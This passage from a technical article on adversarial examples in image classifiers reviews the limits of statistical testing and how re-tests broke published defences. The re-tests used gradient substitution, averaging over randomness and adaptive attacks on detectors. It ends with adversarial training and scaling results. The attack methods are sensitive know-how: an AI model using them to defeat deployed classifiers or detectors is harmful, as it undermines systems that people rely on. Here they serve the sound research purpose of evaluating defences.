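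A perfect score on 10,000 images therefore supports an error rate of at most 0.03%. To support a rate of one in a million, the tester needs three million images without an error, and a rate of one in a billion requires three billion. A person checking one label per second without a break would need 95 years for the last sample. Perfect scores are also rare in practice. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 classifier in 2021 fell well short of one even on unaltered images.

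Safety engineers faced this problem long before adversarial examples became a concern. Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is far too few for a reliable estimate.

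Developers usually repair the program after a failure and test it again, but the remaining faults get harder to find. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They extended this trend to the reliability that a flight would require and calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

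A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures. This concern is even greater with neural networks, because retraining changes weights that affect how every image is labelled. Shu, Xi and Kamhoua, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, trained ten networks of the same design on the same handwritten digits, varying only the random starting weights. Each misread between 1.2% and 3.5% of the ordinary test digits. The researchers then sampled 1,000 altered versions of a handwritten "1" from a region they had located with an attack. Three networks labelled all of these images correctly, and two labelled none correctly. The changes were fairly large, with an average L2 distance of 5.3, but the result shows that a test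 of one network may reveal little about another with nearly the same accuracy.

A test that finds no errors can also support a correct estimate of the error rate and still miss a fault. Bak and Tran simulated a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters between two aircraft. When the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other, the batches averaged 0.07 collisions, or seven in all, so at least 93 batches had none. A tester with one of those batches could have claimed a collision rate of at most two in a million, and would have been right, since the rate across all the simulations was about one in 21 million. But the system still had a fault that an exhaustive search could find. In the simulated collisions with changing height, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

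Before Bak and Tran's work, other researchers had evaluated the collision-avoidance networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters based on how aircraft actually manoeuvre. Bak and Tran note that such a study compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. It doesn't establish whether the system is safe, and a system that prevents many collisions can pass even if it causes a few new ones.

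### Random draws and an attacker's choice

The 3/N bound applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test images. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and say that no one knows how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. If a tester samples photographs taken in summer, the bound covers other summer photographs from the same source, but not photographs taken in snow or with a different camera.

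An attacker searches for images that fool the classifier rather than drawing them at random. Suppose that one in a billion of the allowed images around a picture fools the classifier. Random testing would almost always miss these images, but an attacker who finds one can submit it repeatedly, and the classifier will fail every time. Of the 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed images, 10³⁷⁷¹ would fool the classifier.

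Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing is insufficient for security because it gives a lower bound on failures, and security requires an upper bound. A tester who has found n failing inputs knows that there are at least n, but would like to know that there are at most n. Their argument is right for an attacker's inputs but too strong as a claim about failure rates. A random sample does give an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the failure rate for inputs from the same source. That bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose inputs that fail more often.

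The linear classifier from the attack experiments shows how far apart the two can be. The worst change within 8/255 was certain to turn its dog into a cat, while random ups and downs of the same size almost never did. Each of the 3,072 values raises or lowers the score by 0.000314, so the random effects average zero, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of their total, is

0.000314 × √3072 ≈ 0.017

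The label would flip only if the score fell from 0.5 to below zero, a drop of nearly 29 standard deviations, so the chance of a flip was below 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

The label flips only if at least 2,333 of the 3,072 values, about 76%, move in the harmful direction. When each value moves up or down at random, about half move in the harmful direction, and with so many values the share is almost never far from half. More than 10⁷⁰⁰ combinations of ups and downs still flip the label, though they are a negligible share of all the combinations. An attacker who knows the weights can write one down immediately.

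In this example, the attacker's change has about 55 (√3072) times the typical effect of random noise. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of values, so random testing gets worse at finding such changes as images get larger. The noise would have to be more than 14 times as large, moving every value by nearly half of its full range, to flip the label even once in 44 tries.

### Large random noise and small chosen changes

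Real networks aren't linear, so the calculation needs experimental support. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of change on the same pictures. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. They computed the gradient for each picture and tried 256 distances along its direction, up to an L2 distance of 5, to find the shortest one that flipped the label.

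The researchers then drew 2,000 random changes from a ball around each picture whose label they could flip in this way. The ball's radius was one, two, five or ten times the size of the successful attack. A single pair of CIFAR-10 classes has 2,000 test pictures, so each radius required more than two million noisy images. They counted a picture as vulnerable to noise if even one of its 2,000 changes flipped the label.

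They did the same with small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and German traffic signs, and tested two ready-made networks on 20,480 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the results for test images, using medians over several pairs of classes for the first three collections.

| | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 784 | 2,700 | 3,072 | 150,528 | 150,528 |
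| Pictures flipped by the attack | 53.01% | 77.00% | 89.96% | 94.2% | 97.07% |
| Of these, flipped by noise up to 2 times the attack's size | 0.09% | 0.36% | 0.17% | not computed | not computed |
| Up to 5 times | 13.35% | 5.1% | 2.57% | not computed | not computed |
| Up to 10 times | 57.43% | 36.07% | 40.57% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

On about 97% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures, noise up to five times the size of the attack failed to fool the network in all 2,000 attempts. Testing with noise alone would have made these networks seem very stable. The ImageNet networks withstood noise best, even though the attack worked on nearly all of their pictures. This is consistent with random testing getting worse as the number of values in a picture grows, but the networks and tasks also differed, so the number of values may not be the only cause.

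The attacks' average L2 size on the CIFAR-10 test pictures ranged from 0.35 to 1.47, depending on the pair of classes, while the standard L2 budget is 0.5. The first row of percentages is therefore not a robust accuracy at the standard budget, though this doesn't affect the comparison with noise.

Sutton and colleagues also proved a bound for the simplest case, a flat decision boundary at distance d from the picture. If the noise comes from a ball of radius r around a picture with n values, the chance that one draw flips the label is at most

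½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 3 in 10²⁸ with noise at five times the distance and about one in ten million with noise at ten times the distance.

Those probabilities are far too low to explain the experiment. At one in ten million, 2,000 draws would have only a 0.02% chance of flipping a picture, but Sutton and colleagues flipped about 40% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 pictures. This could be because real boundaries curve, or because the attack tried only one direction, so the boundary may have been closer than measured. If the true distance were half the measured distance, the bound for the largest noise would rise to about one in a hundred, and 2,000 draws would probably include a few flips. The experiment therefore supports the contrast between chosen and random changes, but the formula for flat boundaries isn't a reliable guide to how many random tests a real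 network needs.

Random testing does work in one of their models, where two classes fill the two halves of a ball with no gap between them. In high dimensions, almost all the points in each half lie very close to the flat surface where the halves meet, so a random change has a fair chance of pushing a point across, however many dimensions there are. With a fixed gap between the halves, this chance shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. A gap between the pictures and the boundary protects the classifier against small disturbances, but it also makes the remaining weakness much harder to find with random noise.

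Shu and colleagues go further and conjecture that the regions containing adversarial examples have zero probability mass, in which case random tests would never find them. This can't be true for an ordinary network tested with random noise that can reach every nearby image, because each clear error is surrounded by a small zone of other errors, and the noise has some chance of landing there. The conjecture could still hold for natural photographs if cameras never produce images in those zones, but nobody has shown that.

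### Choosing tests by coverage

If random inputs rarely reach a blind spot, a tester can try more varied ones. Goodfellow and Papernot suggest that methods closer to testing may offer partial assurance where proofs are too difficult. Their example is fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs. The tester then has to decide when they have tried enough different inputs.

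Software engineers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. The testing tool DeepXplore applies a similar idea to networks with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (the individual units in its layers) that at least one test input has switched on. Researchers dispute whether higher coverage helps to find defects, and even full coverage could leave many of them undetected. Jia and Rinard's smaller network has 250 neurons in its hidden layers. If each neuron can be switched on, at most 250 well-chosen inputs are enough for full coverage, and those inputs could miss all of the roughly 27,000 points where the network disagrees with the table. Coverage can't rise after that, so the tester can't use it to tell whether more testing is needed.

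Errors depend on how strongly neurons respond and in what combination, and a count of neurons that have been on at least once measures neither. A tester could try to cover every on-off pattern instead of every neuron, but 250 neurons have up to 2²⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10⁷⁵, which is again too many to test.

Combinatorial testing tries every combination of settings for any two or three factors, but not for all the factors together. This makes sense if most faults depend on only a few factors. An image within 8 grey levels of a CIFAR-10 picture has about 4.7 million pairs of pixel values, and each pair has 17 × 17 = 289 possible settings. Each image tests one setting of every pair, so about 6,100 random images would cover nearly all of the 1.4 billion pair settings.

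That test is practical, but it would almost certainly find nothing wrong with the linear classifier, because no pair of values matters much on its own and at least 2,333 values have to move in the harmful direction together. The method is better suited to a short list of conditions that a tester can name, such as weather, time of day and camera angle. Ten conditions with five settings each have almost ten million combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of settings from different conditions. A tester could learn that a classifier fails on wet roads at night, but wouldn't learn much about small changes to individual pixels.

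### Accepting a small failure rate

Some researchers think that removing every adversarial example is the wrong goal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare classifiers by their probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that a classifier still gives the correct label y after a random change δ to a picture x:

PR = P(f(x + δ) = y)

The tester chooses the largest allowed change and the distribution of δ. An image with a few adversarial examples nearby can have a probabilistic robustness very close to 1 but a robust accuracy of zero under the same limit. Zhang and colleagues consider probabilistic robustness more practical, because many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level.

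Aviation offers some support for this view, because it tolerates a small risk of catastrophic failure. The usual requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is fewer than one such failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini say this amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which they don't find unreasonable. If society accepts a small risk from an aircraft's other systems, it seems odd to demand that an image classifier never fail.

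However, the case for a tolerable rate assumes that failures happen by chance. The linear classifier's probabilistic robustness is almost perfect under random changes, yet an attacker can fool it on that picture every time. PRBench suggests that making a model robust to attacks also makes it robust to random changes, but not the reverse. Across 229 trained models, training against attacks usually improved both robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness, and in most cases did so better than methods designed for probabilistic robustness. Methods that targeted only random changes gave better accuracy on ordinary pictures but less protection against attacks.

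Probabilistic robustness is a sensible measure when there is no attacker, but the score depends on which random changes the tester chose. A high score under independent pixel noise does not guarantee reliability under glare or motion blur. The tester would need to know how often such effects occur where the classifier will operate, which is the same problem of representative testing that Littlewood and Strigini described for software in 1993.

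Confirming a very low failure rate also takes many runs. Nobody has to inspect the altered images, because they keep the original picture's label, but the 3/N rule still applies. To support a failure rate below one in a million around a single picture, a tester needs three million random changes without an error. For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, that comes to 30 billion runs. Zhang and colleagues point to estimation methods that can reduce this number by using the network's internal workings, but the result is still a probability for the chosen kind of noise.

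## Repeated tests of published defences: how often a passed test was overturned

Researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples usually test it by attacking their own network and reporting how many pictures it still labels correctly. Other researchers have repeated many of these tests under the same budgets, and have often found adversarial examples that the original researchers missed. These repeats give some idea of how much confidence a good result deserves.

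### Ten detectors

Some defences try to detect altered pictures so that the system can reject them, rather than label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded all ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on this approach.

Carlini and Wagner first attacked the classifier as if there were no detector, but with a stronger attack than the papers had used. Six of the ten detection methods were much less effective than their authors had believed. One of them, a second network that reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of the examples made by two simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. They then attacked the classifier and the detector together, and the altered pictures got past both. The average L2 size of the change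 rose from 0.169 to 0.227, which was still too small to see.

Another detector relied on a quirk of the data. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the border pixels are nearly always exactly zero, and a typical attack changes them slightly. Its designers had mistaken the resulting statistical difference for a general property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

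They nearly failed to break one of the ten detectors, which runs the network many times with random neurons switched off and rejects a picture if the outputs vary too much. In their first attack on the classifier and detector together, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They traced the failure to the loss function and replaced it. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that this defence worked.

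### Hidden gradients

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven hid the gradient that an attacker needs. New attacks overcame six of these seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker.

A defence can hide its gradient by including an operation with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, although raising it to 0.71 changes a zero to a one. Athalye and colleagues ran each picture forwards through the real encoding, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when working backwards to compute the gradient. The resulting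 gradient was slightly wrong at every step but accurate enough over many steps.

Other defences make random changes to the picture before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. Athalye and colleagues carried out a stronger attack of this kind that had been dismissed as "computationally impossible" in the paper proposing one of these defences.

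A gradient can also shrink to nothing or grow without limit when a defence performs many calculations in sequence. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean each picture before classification, has this problem. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step changed nothing.

By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Almost none had in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether the better testing had helped. They circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques.

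The table gives some claimed and re-tested accuracies from the two studies, all at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy after re-test | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
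| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The k-winners-take-all defence is designed to hide the gradient. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, which makes the class scores jump, so the gradient at any one point describes only a tiny region around it. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the slope over a wider area by averaging across 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture, and used that estimate to guide their attack.

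Hidden gradients don't explain every failure. One detector checked whether random noise changed a picture's class scores in an unusual way. Standard attacks made pictures that were easy to spot, because the network scored the wrong label either far too high or only just above the others. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each picture until its class scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detection rate fell from a claimed 71.4% to zero. The original tests had used capable attacks with the wrong goal.

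### Results that should have looked wrong

Some of the original papers contained evidence that the attacks they used for testing were failing. The paper on the error-correcting defence reported an accuracy of nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5, half of the full range of pixel values. With that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then get more than a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set right. Another paper claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits after changes to 55 pixels, although earlier research had found that changing 25 was enough to make people change their minds about the digit.

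Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs. One is that an attacker who knows the weights does worse than one who doesn't. Others are that a single step works better than many, and that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. The first sign appeared in the paper on thermometer encoding, which combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy against an attack with full access to the network, but only 67% against examples made for a different network.

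A weak attack can also harm the defence, because adversarial training uses an attack to produce its training pictures. Athalye and colleagues reduced the combined defence's accuracy from 80% to 30%, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The encoding had made the network easier to fool, although the original test had shown the opposite.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues devised a check that can expose a weak attack (*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, 2022). They plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the network and see whether the attack used in the defence's original evaluation can find one.

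For each test picture, the tester usually draws 999 random altered versions from within the budget, and one more with every value changed by the full amount allowed. The tester keeps all of the network's layers except the last, and trains a new last layer to put the original picture and the 999 versions in one class and the extreme version in another. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the modified network is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified network. Zimmermann and colleagues did this for 512 CIFAR-10 pictures per defence and required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. They also tried a random search, because an attack's success is not evidence that it is strong if random guessing would succeed too.

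The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven. For one, the original attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Its code had let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and used 75 steps instead of 20, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector, originally tested with an attack that did not try to evade it. Its robust accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%.

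Two flawed tests still passed the check. In one, the attack tried to move pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label. When the network had misread the unaltered picture, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The check couldn't reveal this error because it uses a modified network that makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. In the other test, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

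The figure of eleven out of thirteen measures how often the check catches a test that is known to be bad, because all thirteen defences had either been broken already or were broken during the study. It doesn't estimate how many published tests are flawed. Failing the check makes the reported accuracy poor evidence of robustness, because the same attack would have missed an adversarial example that was certainly there, but it doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

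### Re-tests since 2024

"Ensemble everything everywhere" describes a more recent defence that raised some hopes. The defence makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, classifies them at several layers of the network, and combines the results with a rule that limits the influence of any one layer. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also showed that when an attack could change a blank image without limit to get it classified as "cat", the resulting image had the features of a cat. This seemed a good sign, because many robust networks behave this way.

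Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the original test passed the planted-example check only 60% of the time. They then trained the defence from its released code and attacked it on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. AutoAttack, the standard battery of attacks, left 61.8% accuracy, and PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. The largest drop, to 32.6%, came from making the adversarial examples on a copy of the network that simply averaged the layers' answers, then submitting them to the real network. Averaging the gradient over the defence's random choices reduced accuracy to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%. They could not re-test the largest version, which was also adversarially trained, because its code was not public.

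An earlier version of the re-test had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, so it overstated how badly the defence had failed. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the bug. The corrected attack saved the altered pictures and used a separate program to evaluate them.

Researchers have also disputed the results for purification with diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. The defence adds noise to a picture to try to mask the attacker's change, uses the model to remove the noise, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

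Purification is hard to test for the reasons Athalye and colleagues described in 2018. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) mentions extremely deep calculations, vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and randomness. The full gradient calculation for DiffPure didn't easily fit in memory, so the original tests used an approximation, which later work identified as a flaw, according to *ADBM* (2024). *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a re-test with exact gradients, which saved memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 55.96%, and that of GDMP, another purification method, fell from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%.

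These corrections are large, but DiffPure kept most of its reported accuracy, unlike the defences in the table. It is unclear whether it will keep the remaining accuracy, since *ADBM* also describes the improved re-tests as insufficient.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, report a record 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet for a purification method, under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. They say the method doesn't rely on hidden gradients, and it needs fewer than 38 denoising steps instead of 1,000, which makes the full gradient easier to compute. However, they also conjecture that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", which is close to describing a hidden gradient. The 44.23% deserves caution until other researchers test the method with attacks designed for it, particularly as AutoAttack missed so much in the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence.

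### How far the record generalises

The results of these studies can't be added up to give an overall failure rate, because the studies overlap and none drew a random sample. Six of the thirteen defences that Zimmermann and colleagues checked were also among the thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that each illustrated a different idea, though they chose them before they knew the results and reported every case. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail also have less reason to publish.

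Even a random sample of thirteen could not rule out that many published defences are sound. If a fifth of them were, all thirteen in the sample would still be unsound about 5% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues mention hundreds of proposals, so a fifth would be dozens.

The 2018 study is less open to the charge of picking easy targets, because it covered every defence at the conference that claimed, without proof, to resist an attacker with full access. Two of the nine survived, and both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the better-known one's accuracy below 47% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Later work has mostly confirmed that adversarial training is an exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and doesn't carry over to other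 threat models.

The published claims for both surviving defences were modest. The lesser-known one had a reported accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual budget, and the re-test gave 15%. A test result can therefore hold up for years, but the results that have held up best are for networks that an attacker can still fool on a large share of pictures.

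## Training experiments: attacked images and synthetic data

Both defences that survived the 2018 re-tests used adversarial training, which means attacking the network while it is still learning. The leading networks on RobustBench all rely on this method. Their scores have risen considerably since 2017, largely because researchers found a way to train on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

### One training step

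Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no value in δ exceeds 8/255

Here f_θ is the network, L is the loss, and E is the average over pictures. The attacker's maximization is inside the developer's minimization, so people call this a min-max problem.

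Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD, the attack that takes many small steps along the gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe typical settings. One training step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled pictures.
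2. It moves each picture to a random point within the budget and takes 10 PGD steps of 2/255 towards higher loss, leaving the weights alone.
3. It computes the loss on the attacked pictures. Many developers add a term for the unaltered pictures, to balance the two kinds of accuracy.
4. It works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each weight, and changes the weights slightly to lower it.

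The network changes slightly after each batch, so the attack has to start again for the next one. A fixed stock of adversarial examples wouldn't have the same effect, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found when they retrained a network on stored universal changes.

Attacking images during training takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues measure it in forward passes, where one pass means running an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes. An adversarial step takes 27, about nine times as many: 20 for the attack, one for the clean scores that the attack needs, and six for the loss and the weight update.

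Mądry and colleagues put the method in this min-max form in 2017. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed their CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinarily trained network of a similar design had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### Why robustness needs more pictures

Even a perfect solution to the min-max problem would make the network robust only around its training pictures, and robustness on test pictures often falls behind during training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes "robust overfitting", in which robust accuracy on the test pictures falls while the training loss keeps improving. Clean accuracy holds steady, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the problem.

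Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the problem in a very simple setting with two classes, where the pictures in each class form a bell-shaped cloud around a centre. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) summarises their finding that even in this setting, a classifier needs significantly more examples to be robust than to be accurate.

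A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of a picture's 3,072 values averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with random noise of standard deviation 4. A single value is then weak evidence of which animal the picture shows. To build a linear classifier, the developer reverses the signs of the values in the cat pictures, averages each value across all the training pictures, and uses the averages as weights.

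In a classifier trained on a single picture, every weight is mostly noise. The classifier still labels about 99.9% of new pictures correctly, because the noise in its 3,072 weights largely cancels out when it adds up their contributions.

If an attacker may move each value by 0.5, they can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Sizes are never negative, so they don't cancel, and a weight that is pure noise helps the attacker as much as a correct weight of the same size. With ten training pictures instead of one, the noise in the weights shrinks to about a third, and robust accuracy rises from about 2% to above 99%.

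Extra training images helped real networks too. In October 2020, researchers released two networks with the same design, WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give its depth and width). According to RobustBench, robust accuracy rose from 57.14% without extra data to 65.87% with it, and clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%.

### Pictures from a generator

Suitable extra photographs are limited, but a diffusion model can generate as many images as a developer's computing power allows. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images in *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021). CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a compilation of benchmark results, lists 66.1% robust accuracy for their WideResNet-70-16, about the same as the 2020 network with extra data.

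In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used newer generators and up to 50 million generated pictures. Huang and colleagues report that this brought the same design to 70.69% accuracy on attacked images and 93.25% on clean ones.

It is odd that training on generated pictures helps, because Wang's generator learned only from the classifier's own training set and can't add any information about dogs that those photographs don't contain. But it can produce plausible pictures that lie between them. A classifier trained on a steady supply of new pictures also has less opportunity to memorise the quirks of old ones. Huang and colleagues call this method arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far, which fits that explanation.

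### How far more computing could take it

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, asked whether networks stay vulnerable simply because nobody has trained on a large enough scale. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted a formula to the losses on attacked test pictures:

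loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, and it is larger for a worse generator. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many pictures. Doing both takes more than 350 times as much computation.

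According to the formula, the previous record-holder, a network with 267 million weights and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computing on more pictures, reached 71.59%.

The largest network had 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million generated pictures drawn from a pool of 300 million different ones, with one real CIFAR-10 photograph mixed in for every seven generated. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Another network trained only on 300 million generated pictures and still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

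By Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with a perfect generator and unlimited computing. They put human accuracy at about the same level and estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match it. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years, and is roughly 700 million times the computing used for their own best network. By their formula, the best use of that computing would be a network with a few trillion weights, trained on tens of trillions of pictures, each 32 pixels wide.

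The plateau comes from the fitted constant E. For a perfect generator, they estimate E at 0.48, and they convert losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their results:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

Setting E to 0.48 gives a ceiling of 89.8%. But they also fitted a more complicated formula, which puts E at 0.52. The same line then gives a ceiling of about 87%, and no amount of computing would reach 90%. The figure of 10³⁰ is therefore fragile. The target is almost exactly at the predicted ceiling, so a small error in E could mean that reaching it takes much less computing, or that it is impossible.

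They fitted a third, simpler curve that has no plateau built in. For one of their best generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 after 10²⁵ operations, while the other two formulas put the minimum possible loss with that generator at about 0.55. The researchers describe the three approaches as giving similar results, which is roughly true for the recommended network size but not for whether the loss has a lower limit.

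The estimate for human accuracy also extends the curve about four billion times beyond the largest run in the main fit, which used about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. All the runs used one family of networks, one collection of pictures and one training method. The formula did predict the losses for two generator settings that the researchers had left out of the fit, and training planned with it set a new record using about six times the computing of the largest fitted run. This is good evidence that robustness will improve slowly if developers only scale up the 2024 method, but the evidence for a ceiling at 90% is much weaker.

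### When the attack changes what the picture shows

To find out what might cause such a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and later the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

On average, the three people named the original class for about 64% of the attacked pictures, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

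The researchers' stricter count is a little lower. They accepted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges named the original class, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. Some of the invalid pictures had gained what looked like features of a bird, deer or dog. The rest had become too unclear to recognise.

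A picture only counts as an adversarial example if a person would still give it its original label, so these 727 pictures aren't evidence of blind spots. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, which means the standard score exaggerates the weakness. But the network still got 1,902 valid pictures wrong, which is most of its original errors and about a fifth of the remaining test set.

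The study was small, and the judges knew the project. The pictures they saw were designed to fool a network rather than people, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. Its close match with the predicted plateau could be a coincidence. Earlier work cited in the paper found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. If that is right, the human figure might fall as networks become more robust.

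Attacks used in training can also produce invalid pictures. In one example, the 10-step attack changed a picture of a horse so that it could pass for either a horse or a dog. Training on such a picture with the label "horse" teaches the network a doubtful label, although nobody has measured how much harm this does.

### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the RobustBench results available in July 2026. The leading CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It used MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The network has the same design as Bartoldson's best network and almost the same clean accuracy, so MeanSparse probably added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy to that network or a very similar one. MeanSparse also led on ImageNet, with a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%, at half the perturbation budget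 used for CIFAR-10.

The table shows the progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
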